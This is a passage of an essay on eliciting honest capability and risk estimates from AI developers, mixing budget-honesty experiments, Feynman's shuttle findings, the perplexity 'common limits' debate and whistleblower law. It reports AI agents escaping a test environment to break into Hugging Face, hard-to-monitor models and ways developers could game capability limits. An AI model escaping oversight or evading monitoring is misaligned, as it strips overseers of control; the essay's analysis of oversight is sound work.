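> 1. Suppose three engineers spend March to May 2026 improving the tools around Opus 4.6. In June they give it 20 week-long tasks that entry-level researchers on your team finished last year, with the same written instructions and no further help. A reviewer who doesn't know who did the work judges the results. What is the chance that the reviewer accepts at least 16 of the 20?
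>
> 2. What is the chance that Anthropic's models improve on a fixed index of abilities at least twice as fast between June and August 2026 as they did on average in 2024?
>
> The possible answers to both are below 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–25%, 25–50%, 50–75%, 75–90%, above 90%, or "I can't judge".

The first question replaces "could be made into" with a test someone can run. A claim about what is possible can never be proved wrong, since more work on the tools might always have succeeded. The reviewer's pass mark of 16 is arbitrary, and staff may think a real replacement would need 19, but they would all be forecasting the same event. Anthropic would need to run the test for at least a few teams to score the answers. The second question covers the partial speed-up that METR thought was missing, without relying on people's own sense of how much faster they work, which METR's trial suggests may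 be unreliable.

Anthropic would also have to change how it ran the survey. Staff would answer before seeing anyone else's reply, and someone with no part in the release decision would collect the forms. That person could recheck every answer or a random sample, and would publish the first and final answers side by side. People who answered "I can't judge" would not be counted among those who think the event unlikely.

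A narrow, precise question is easier to check but can miss more. For example, a model could fail the 20 tasks because it handles office politics badly and still be able to do most of a laboratory's experimental work. Asking several narrow questions about different abilities reduces this problem, though each one takes more staff time.

### A measurement instead of an opinion

A developer could avoid surveys by reporting something that a computer measures. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Models read text in small chunks called tokens, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. If a model gives the token that comes next a probability of 50% every time, its perplexity is 2. At 25%, it is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of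 perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, and lower is better. The loss is a proper scoring rule applied to the model's predictions.

Pachocki measured his models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. One example he gave was a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

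OpenAI published measurements for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's unreleased model from November is at 0.732, so at the recent pace the company would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months.

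This question is worded better than Anthropic's survey in several ways. The answer is a number on a fixed scale that a developer can measure before reinforcement learning begins, and nobody has to imagine better tools. But the other half of the rule is vague. Developers could argue for years about whether they had reached a milestone in understanding AI, and a developer that wanted to move on would have a stake in saying that it had.

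Per-token scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict. Two models that predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 600, would score 1.0 and 0.75 per token if one split the page into 600 tokens and the other into 800. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble a shared set of text fairly easily. OpenAI's own series may also be distorted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that it doesn't correct for a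 change in how the company's models split text after GPT-4.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own, and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it would make a poor limit.

His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, gives the fullest account of his figures. It compares OpenAI's log-perplexity with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models.

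| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss, though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki had acknowledged this gap, and his limits would include other measurements. It is unclear whether those would be given enough weight to stop a model like o3.

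Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. Once a limit exists, a developer wants its loss to look worse than it could be, just as the division head wants a low target. The scoring rule doesn't help, because it rewards good predictions and the developer would now prefer slightly bad ones. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says a developer could make the predictions worse without weakening the finished model by changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or leaving a mismatch between the formats of the test text and the training text. Some of these could happen without any intent to cheat. The developer would lose almost nothing, since neither customers nor staff use the raw pretrained model.

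Kaplan works for a company that the limit would bind, so he has a stake in the argument. But Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, had made the same point two days earlier. They imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every Z in the test text. An auditor would notice that trick at once. Catching subtler tricks would require technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company switches to predicting several tokens at a time for good technical reasons.

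They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard can be improved and a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case. Pachocki's post doesn't name a judge.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. As evidence, he cites four recent Claude models, among which those with larger pretrained bases scored better in Anthropic's automated checks for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). He calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most aware that it might be under test, which could have improved its score.

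Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks the index is harder to game, because a developer that wants a low score must either make its product worse or lie. That is less convincing for models a company keeps to itself, because there is no product to make worse. A developer could also get a low score by testing a model with poor tools. Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speed-up on the coding test with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with the experimental ones. Anthropic published both numbers, but a company trying to stay under a limit would have reason to publish only the lower one. To address this, Kaplan would have independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's.

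## Judge how much honesty to expect without incentives

Someone who gains from a false answer may give one even to a precise question. Recipients who can neither pay for accuracy nor check the result have to rely on the forecaster's reluctance to lie. Accounting researchers have been measuring that reluctance in laboratories for 25 years. On average, participants lie for money but stop short of the biggest lie they could tell, and small changes in the setting can change the results a lot.

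### The cost-report experiment

The usual experiment turns Antle and Eppen's budgeting model into a game. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, ran a typical version with students at Georgia Tech.

1. The researchers draw a production cost between 4,000 and 6,000 lira, an invented currency, and show it to a participant who plays a division manager.
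2. The manager writes a budget, which can be any figure from the true cost up to 6,000.
3. Headquarters, which exists only on paper, pays the full budget and never learns the true cost.
4. The manager keeps the difference, on top of a fixed salary.

The salary was worth $8.33, and every 100 lira of slack added $0.83. A manager with a true cost of 5,000 lira earned $8.33 for an honest report and $16.67 for reporting 6,000. If people cared only about money, every manager would report 6,000 every time.

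Researchers score each report by the share of the available slack that the manager takes. If the cost is 5,000, a manager can take at most 1,000. A manager who reports 5,800 takes 800, or 80%.

In 2001, Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser published the study that later researchers built on. According to Hobson and colleagues' summary, participants gave up money to make honest or partly honest reports, and they did not lie more when lying paid more. In later versions without controls, people have taken most but not all of the slack. Managers in Church and colleagues' study took 81% of it when they kept the whole gain for themselves.

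### Why people stop part of the way

Evans and his colleagues did not find that bigger payoffs produced bigger lies. We would expect them to under the simplest explanation, which is that people dislike making false statements and weigh this against the money.

People may also care about looking honest. Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens (2019) found in *How Far Will Managers Go to Look Like a Good Steward* that managers in their experiments seemed to care more about appearing to look after investors' money than about doing so. When the managers had some choice over how to classify costs in their reports, they recorded part of their own pay as production costs.

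Some of the lying may come from a sense of fairness. An honest report gives the superior the whole profit, so a subordinate who thinks an even split is fair has to lie to get one. To separate honesty from fairness, Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, had some subordinates state the cost as a fact and others make a request that made no factual claim. Suppose a project brings in 200 and really costs 100. "The project costs 150" and "I offer you 50 of the profit" leave both people with 50, but only the first is a lie. If people ask for less when they have to state a cost, the difference measures their reluctance to lie.

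### When the recipient can say no

Rankin and colleagues found that subordinates took less slack when they had to state a cost, but only if they had the final say over the budget. When the superior could reject the budget, having to state a cost made no difference. The researchers suggest that subordinates then saw the exchange as a negotiation, in which each side looks after itself.

Douthit and Stevens suspected that something else had reduced honesty in that experiment. Subordinates knew what the superior earned, which could have drawn their attention to an even split. Douthit and Stevens repeated the experiment with the superior's pay either known to subordinates or kept secret. The superior could reject any budget, and each group had 15 subordinates who played 20 rounds. The table shows the share of available slack they asked for.

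| | Subordinate states the cost | Subordinate offers a share of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Superior's pay secret | 41% | 61% |
| Superior's pay known | 49% | 56% |

Requiring subordinates to state a cost reduced slack by 20 percentage points when they didn't know their superior's pay. When they did know it, the reduction was 7 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. Employees seldom know how a particular budget affects their superior's income, so the first condition is probably closer to a real workplace.

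Neither side earns anything from a rejected project, but superiors in this experiment rejected between 22% and 34% of budgets. In a second experiment, superiors were more likely to reject a budget presented as a statement of cost than an equally generous one presented as an offer. They seemed willing to lose money to punish a suspected lie. They could also set the subordinate's salary. Subordinates took less slack when they were paid more, but the reduction didn't cover the cost of the higher salary.

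The power to reject budgets works better when the superior has a good idea of the true figure. In Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, 96 MBA students took turns as producers and managers for at least 40 rounds, so everyone learned how much a producer could be expected to make. The power to reject roughly halved the padding in budgets. Managers who accepted some padding got more effort from their producers in return, so rejecting every padded budget would have been a mistake.

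A superior can also announce a limit and refuse every budget above it. Suppose again that a project brings in 100 and costs between 50 and 90, with every cost equally likely. A superior who accepts every budget from a selfish subordinate earns 10. If the superior refuses anything above 75, the subordinate asks for 75 whenever the true cost is 75 or less, which happens 62.5% of the time. The superior earns 25 in those cases, or 15.6 on average over all cases. The firm loses every project that costs more than 75, although all of them would have made money. The superior also has to keep to the limit when a subordinate asks for 80, even though accepting would earn 20.

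A superior may earn more by accepting every budget than by setting a limit, if subordinates are honest enough. In this example, the average cost is 70 and the average available slack is 20. If subordinates take half the slack, a superior who accepts every budget earns 100 − 70 − 10 = 20. Accepting every budget earns more than the limit as long as subordinates take less than about 72% of the slack. This assumes that everyone asks for exactly 75 under the limit, so it understates what the superior would earn with a limit if some people still honestly reported costs below it. Managers in Church and colleagues' study took 81% of the slack, and at that level the superior would earn more with the limit.

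### When the recipient knows roughly what the answer should be

Better information can make people more honest even if the recipient can't act on it. Abdel-Rahim, Liu and Stevens (2021) tested this with 150 business students in *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit*. Subordinates requested a budget to cover costs of 4 to 6 lira a unit and kept whatever exceeded the true cost. In some rounds, an information system showed the superior one of eight narrow bands, such as 4.30 to 4.50, which had a 90% chance of containing the true cost. The superior had to pay the budget regardless, but the subordinate had to hand in the request in person. Someone asking for 6 when the band was 4.30 to 4.50 therefore had to face a person who could see that the request was almost certainly padded.

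In one group, a computerized coin flip decided whether the superior had the system, and in the other, the superior chose. The table shows the share of available slack that subordinates took.

| | Coin flip decides | Superior chooses |
|---|---|---|
| No information system | 80% | 82% |
| Information system | 44% | 59% |
| Information system, more responsible subordinates | 37% | 66% |
| Information system, less responsible subordinates | 49% | 55% |

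The system nearly halved slack when it was assigned by chance. It reduced slack less when the superior had asked for it, and subordinates took the request as a sign of distrust. They rated the superior's trust in them at 28 out of 100 when the superior chose the system and 58 when the superior declined it. The weaker effect came mainly from subordinates who had scored high on a personality questionnaire about responsibility. They said they felt less obliged to be honest with a superior who had chosen to watch them. Each group had only 15 such people, and the evidence that they reacted differently from the others is weak by the usual statistical standards.

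Choosing to impose a control doesn't always offend the people it affects. In *The Effect of Risk Management Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Abdel-Rahim, 2016), owners could pay for a system that made high production costs less likely. The system left more money for a dishonest manager to take, so managers saw the investment as a sign of trust. They were more honest with the system, especially when the owner had chosen to buy it.

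Researchers have disagreed about how precise the superior's information should be. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The effect of information systems on honesty in managerial reporting*, found that an information system increased honesty, but a precise one increased it less than a coarse one did. They reasoned that people give up some money to look honest, and that they have to give up more under a precise system. Suppose the true cost is 4.10. If the superior knows only that it lies between 4 and 5, the subordinate can report 5 and still look honest. If the superior knows that it lies between 4 and 4.25, looking honest means giving up nearly all the gain from overstating the cost, and the subordinate may decide to take the maximum.

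Later studies found the opposite. Abdel-Rahim and Stevens found in 2018 that a precise information system produced more honesty than a coarse one. When they reanalysed the 2006 data, they traced the earlier result to unusually honest reports in the later rounds of the coarse group. In *Updated Theory and New Evidence on the Effect of Information System Precision* (2024), Douthit, Majerczyk and McLuckie Thain repeated the 2006 experiment and also found less slack with more precise information. A recipient should therefore probably get the best information it can. This advice also fits Prendergast's example of the Irish company with the well-informed finance department.

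There may be an exception when a lot depends on the report. According to *Earnings benchmarks, information systems, and their impact on the degree of honesty* (2016), an information system made managers less honest when their report decided whether the firm made a profit or a loss, and more honest otherwise. Managers may misreport less out of concern for the firm when their report could ruin it, and monitoring may weaken that concern.

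### Penalties, reminders and promises

Penalties can have the same drawback as monitoring that the superior chooses. In a 2015 experiment by Cardinaels and Yin, described by Abdel-Rahim, Liu and Stevens, superiors could choose a contract that fined subordinates for slack. Choosing it weakened subordinates' own motive to be honest, partly because it signalled distrust. The choice also suggested that other subordinates had been lying, since otherwise the superior would have had less reason to want the fine. A penalty that applies to everyone from the start reveals less about what the superior thinks.

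Reminders that honesty matters cost much less. Requiring a statement of fact is one such reminder, and requiring a signature may be another. Abdel-Rahim, Liu and Stevens cite an experiment on audit reports in which participants playing auditors had to disclose their identity or sign. Those who scored high on responsibility became more honest.

Telling people that the firm wants a truthful budget may also help. Stevens did so in a 2002 experiment, and participants who judged slack to be unethical built less of it. Schatzberg and Stevens found no such link. Hobson and colleagues point out that Schatzberg and Stevens's instructions, like those of Rankin and colleagues, didn't tell participants to expect truthful budgets. Schatzberg and Stevens suggest instead that their participants saw so much padding while playing managers that they came to regard it as normal. Both explanations may be right,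 and the second suggests that an honesty policy won't achieve much in a company where everyone has watched colleagues pad their budgets for years.

People also seem to be more honest with an organization that keeps its promises. Church and colleagues cite a study by Krishnan, Marinich and Shields, which found that subordinates reported more honestly when the organization had kept its unwritten bargain with them. If headquarters invites the head of the pump division to help set the budget, then ignores the head's figure of 100 and imposes 110, it should expect a less honest answer next year.

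### When colleagues share the gain

Church and colleagues ran experiments to find out what happens when a lie also benefits someone else. Each manager had an assistant, who made no decisions. In one condition the manager kept all the slack, and in the other the manager and assistant split it equally. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that the same amount of slack earned the manager the same dollar amount in both conditions.

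Managers took 81% of the available slack when they kept it all and 90% when they shared it with an assistant. It made no difference whether the assistant could see the true cost and the report. The effect of sharing was modest and the two groups had only 87 managers between them, but 43 of the 44 who shared the slack thought the assistant wanted a padded budget.

Church and colleagues conclude that the assistant's share served mainly as an excuse for padding, because managers could tell themselves that the lie helped a colleague. Generosity does not seem to be the reason. In another version, managers could give the assistant either half of the slack or a fifth. They gave a fifth 78% of the time and padded just as much.

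To remove this excuse in a second experiment, the researchers first asked 45 assistants, who would each receive half of any slack, how much the budget should be inflated. Seventeen said not at all. The researchers then showed some managers their assistant's answer before those managers wrote the budget. The true cost was 4,743 lira for everyone, so the most a manager could take was 1,257.

| What the manager knew about the assistant | Average slack | Share of available slack |
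|---|---|---|
| Wanted an honest budget | 473 | 38% |
| Wanted a padded budget | 970 | 77% |
| Nothing | 939 | 75% |

Managers who didn't know what their assistant wanted behaved almost exactly like those whose assistant wanted padding. They seem to have assumed the worst, although more than a third of the assistants wanted the truth. Those assistants may have said so to sound virtuous, but hearing it still halved the slack.

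### From students to AI developers

In these experiments, most participants were students, and a lie earned them perhaps $10 or $20. In games with several rounds, the researchers usually re-paired people at random each round, which gave them little chance to build a reputation with a partner. We can therefore infer little from the exact percentages about how employees of an AI developer would describe a dangerous model, though the direction of the effects may carry over.

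Some features of the laboratory probably make people look more honest than they would be at work. Honesty fell over the rounds of Abdel-Rahim, Liu and Stevens's experiment, and slack was lowest in the first two rounds of Douthit and Stevens's first experiment. Someone who writes a budget or a risk report every few months has far more practice than the participants had. The finding that lying does not rise with the payoff comes from sums of a few dollars, so it may not hold for shares worth a year's salary or more.

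Participants also knew the true cost exactly, so they knew when they were lying. Forecasters usually don't have a single true figure in front of them. Church and colleagues describe an experiment by Christopher Hsee in which participants imagined appraising a house for a seller while secretly engaged to the buyer. They were more willing to lower the price when the house was better than a comparable one in some ways and worse in others, because they could defend a low figure. Evidence about an AI model's abilities is often mixed in the same way, which leaves room for the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

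People at work also face restraints on lying that people in laboratory experiments don't. Colleagues know each other, a lie may come to light years later, and a reputation for honesty is worth keeping. A company report passes through several people, any of whom could object to a false claim, but each could also soften the report. If a test team puts the chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold at 20%, and the team's manager, a vice-president and the communications office each cut the figure they receive by a tenth, the final figure will be about 15%, though nobody will have made a change that they would call a lie.

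Many employees of AI developers own shares in their company, so a report that clears the way for a release benefits its author and most of the author's colleagues. This resembles Church and colleagues' shared-gain condition. Here too, an author who would be ashamed to slant a report for personal profit may feel better about doing it when colleagues also gain.

Many of these employees also hold strong views on AI safety, and it is hard to say whether those views make their reports more honest. Someone who joined a company to make AI safer may insist on reporting bad news, and colleagues who share that concern would leave them no excuse for hiding it. But someone who believes their company is more careful than its rivals could conclude that a delay would make the world more dangerous, and so feel justified in playing down a risk. A worried employee might also exaggerate a risk to win support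 for stronger safeguards.

Before anyone drafts a risk report, a developer could ask all staff anonymously whether the report should give its authors' best estimate even if that delays a release, and then show the authors the result. If most staff say yes, the authors can no longer assume that their colleagues would prefer a flattering number. Church and colleagues' evidence for this comes from only 16 student managers who saw such a result, but the survey would cost very little.

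A developer that calls a risk "acceptable" can't be accused of lying, because the claim is closer to an offer than to a statement of fact. A regulator could instead ask the people who wrote the report for their own estimate of the probability that a model can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, with their names attached. It would also do better to require test records from every developer under a standing rule than to demand them from one company it has begun to suspect. If the students' reactions are any guide, the most conscientious people at that company would resent the demand most.

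## Protect the people who report unwelcome estimates

An estimate usually passes through several managers before it reaches the board. Even if none of them lowers the figure, their summaries can leave out information.

Suppose the pump firm designs a new pump with 30 parts, and the engineer in charge of each part estimates a 1 in 300 chance that it fails in the first year. All 30 engineers write "low risk", and the head of design tells the board that risk is low throughout. The board never learns that the chance of at least one part failing is nearly 10%.

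Managers also soften wording and negotiate estimates. An engineer writes "we don't know why the seal wears", and the head of design changes this to "seal wear is within past experience", hoping the team will fix the problem by spring. If the board has already promised customers a launch date, the head of design may ask whether the engineer's estimate of 1 in 300 could be 1 in 1,000. The engineer can't rule that out, and may agree because the head of design will still be their boss next year.

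### The odds of losing a shuttle

The best-known record of such a gap comes from NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and he reported in an appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

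Feynman read the certification rules and the records of the reviews NASA held before each flight. He interviewed managers and engineers at NASA's Marshall center. He also talked informally with engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, and with an independent engineer who had advised NASA. He reports these estimates of the chance of main engine failure.

| Who estimated | Chance of failure |
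|---|---|
| Independent engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman also made his own estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk of a surprise at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the faults NASA already knew about.

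The engineers at Marshall reported to the managers whose figure was more than 300 times lower than theirs. The manufacturer's engineers were far more confident than NASA's, though, so the split was not simply between engineers and managers. Feynman doesn't say how many people he asked, so the figures are a rough guide to what each group believed. The shuttle's record favours the engineers, as NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing two or more was about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million.

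Feynman offers two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the funding coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they had hardly been communicating with their own engineers. The second possibility is more awkward for a board, because a manager who has never heard the bad estimate can honestly repeat the good one.

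NASA officials also made the risk look smaller by changing what counted as a problem. American aviation rules treat a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no shuttle engine had ever failed. The rubber seals on the booster rockets were not designed to erode at all, but on an earlier flight hot gas had eaten a third of the way through one. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a seal in a test had failed only when the cut was three times as deep.

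Feynman found no such slippage in the shuttle's computer software. A separate group tested each program as a hostile customer would, and NASA treated any error the group found at that stage as very serious. The separate group may not be the only reason for the difference, since software may be easier to test than a rocket engine.

### Whom the checker answers to

Many large firms try something similar with their budgets by giving each division a controller, a finance specialist who prepares its figures. The controller helps the division head run the business and also checks the division's numbers for headquarters. If the head of the northern pump division budgets 85, the controller may know that 100 is likely, but reporting that would hurt a colleague they work with every day.

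One remedy is to make the controller answer mainly to headquarters, but the evidence for it is mixed. In 2006, the accounting researchers Raffi Indjejikian and Michal Matějka found more slack in business units whose controllers concentrated on serving local management. But in 2009, Victor Maas and Matějka found that where firms put more emphasis on the duty to headquarters, controllers felt more conflict between their two roles, and those who felt more conflict were more involved in misreporting. Both studies relied largely on surveys, so the cause could run the other way, with headquarters tightening its hold on controllers in divisions whose figures it already distrusts.

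The direct manager's stake matters too. In *The Behavioral Effects of Social Distance and Residual Claim Distribution*, Kuang, Majerczyk and Yang ran the cost-report experiment with two people above the subordinate, a manager and an owner, who split the surplus left after the subordinate's padding. To make some subordinates feel close to their managers, the researchers first had those subordinates and their managers compete as teams in contests.

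| Manager's share of the surplus | Effect of closeness on padding |
|---|---|
| 50% | Less padding |
| One third | No significant effect |
| 5% | More padding |

Subordinates who felt close to their manager cared more about the manager's loss when the manager had a lot to lose. When the manager had little to lose, they worried less about making a bad impression, apparently because they assumed a friendly manager would want them to do well. In a second study, Kuang and colleagues asked experienced employees about their real managers, and those who felt closer expected more tolerance of padding. A researcher and a team leader at an AI developer are in much the same position if they like each other and both lose little personally when a risk estimate is too low.

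A firm can also remove levels of management, which gives an estimate fewer chances to change. This doesn't necessarily make reports more honest, because each remaining manager supervises more people and knows less about each one's work, and a superior's knowledge is one of the better restraints on padding. In 2010, Hannan, Rankin and Towry studied the number of people reporting to one superior, and Kuang and colleagues list it among the conditions that can make people more or less honest.

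A separate reporting line probably works best when the checker doesn't depend on the unit for anything, including pay, appraisals and their next job. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that makes recommendations to its board. In a September 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Outsiders need those answers to judge whether this reporting line works.

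### Named and anonymous dissent

An organization can also require a report to include the estimates of people who disagree, in their own words and unedited by managers. NASA's budget overseers would then have seen 1 in 300 next to 1 in 100,000 and could have asked why. Most of the evidence for this practice comes from inquiries after something has gone wrong. A written record can help prevent an accident only if someone outside the chain of command reads it in time. The flight reviews recorded the arguments officials used to accept each risk, which helped Feynman trace what had happened but did not stop the launch.

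An undocumented warning is easy to lose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later sent OpenAI about the break-in. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Congress did not mention the warnings. If the employees had been able to file a dated warning with the board's committee, the company would have found it harder to overlook.

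Many people won't openly disagree with a superior, as the accountants in Davis and colleagues' study showed. Anonymity removes that pressure, but it also removes the restraint of facing the recipient or signing one's name. So it seems sensible to collect answers anonymously when the pressure to shade them comes from a superior, and with names when the forecaster would gain from shading them. A safety researcher whose manager wants a release should be able to answer anonymously, but the executive who signs the risk report should not.

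Anonymity also offers less protection in small groups. If four people test a model for biological risk and one estimates 30% while the others estimate 5%, the team leader can probably guess who it was. An outside body could collect the answers and publish only the spread, though it would still need a way to ask the dissenter for reasons.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, gives some of these arrangements legal force. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute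 to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who uses it a monthly update on their report, and pass the reports to directors and officers every quarter, so that warnings reach people above the unit head. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

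The law is much less help to someone who disagrees with an estimate. If a tester believes the chance of a disaster is 1% and the published report gives 0.1%, the tester may struggle to show a specific danger. The tester has a stronger case arguing that the report is materially false, which SB 53 also forbids. Engineers, contractors and sales staff who learn of a problem by accident may fall outside these rules, although other whistleblower laws may cover them.

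The short list of protected recipients includes neither journalists nor private evaluators such as METR. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further by protecting people who go public, but only in limited cases, such as when there is an imminent danger or the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

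Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

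OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company called this a breach of trust and said it did not fire them over safety concerns or for speaking out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. The company released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

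The three replied in public posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies. The table gives their accounts.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
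| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. All three deny giving *The Information*, a technology news outlet, the material for its September article on how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor.

Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported more specifically that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organization that had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation with METR. The disappearing messages fit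 either side's account, because they are a common privacy setting but also prevent an employer from checking what its staff sent.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three or that two of them had worked on the investigation. It is unclear what they shared, whether it was confidential, which rules it broke and whether OpenAI would have fired somebody else for the same conduct. The company has good reason to keep some details private, since publishing them could reveal the information it wants to protect. But it could show them to a neutral reviewer. The three also say OpenAI never raised some of the circulating allegations with them. METR declined to comment on the firings.

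Korbak and colleagues also write that staff still at their former company are now afraid to speak. They may well have heard this from friends there, but they have a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

Even if every dismissal was justified, other employees would have reason to be afraid, because they can't tell what conduct led to each one. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in company shares if fired, and thinks that giving METR a gloomy estimate carries a 2% risk of that. The expected loss is $40,000, and the employee gains nothing personally by being frank. If OpenAI published a rule that plainly allowed the conversation, the perceived risk would fall close to zero, and people who leaked designs would still face dismissal.

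### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

Developers already control much of what evaluators see and publish. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it sometimes reviews the evaluators' text before publication. After one such review, METR (2025) removed a reference to an unpublished draft that OpenAI considered confidential. The reference was about how OpenAI had followed up on METR's advice to set clear criteria for its risk thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change.

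In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that access will talk to staff every day, so staff need to know what they may share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on this, and according to NPR, the research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations in the memo.

Such rules could name the evaluators, list the subjects that staff may discuss with them, and provide a channel that saves the messages. The company's security staff could search those messages for leaked designs, while managers would have no access to individual employees' estimates. The board's safety committee could review any plan to dismiss someone who works with an evaluator before the company carries it out. This would slow the removal of a real leaker, but the company could suspend that person's access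 during the review.

Evaluators should also be free to choose whom they talk to. Feynman went to Marshall and asked the engineers, who put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 300. NASA's managers would have told him 1 in 100,000.

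## Get an independent estimate

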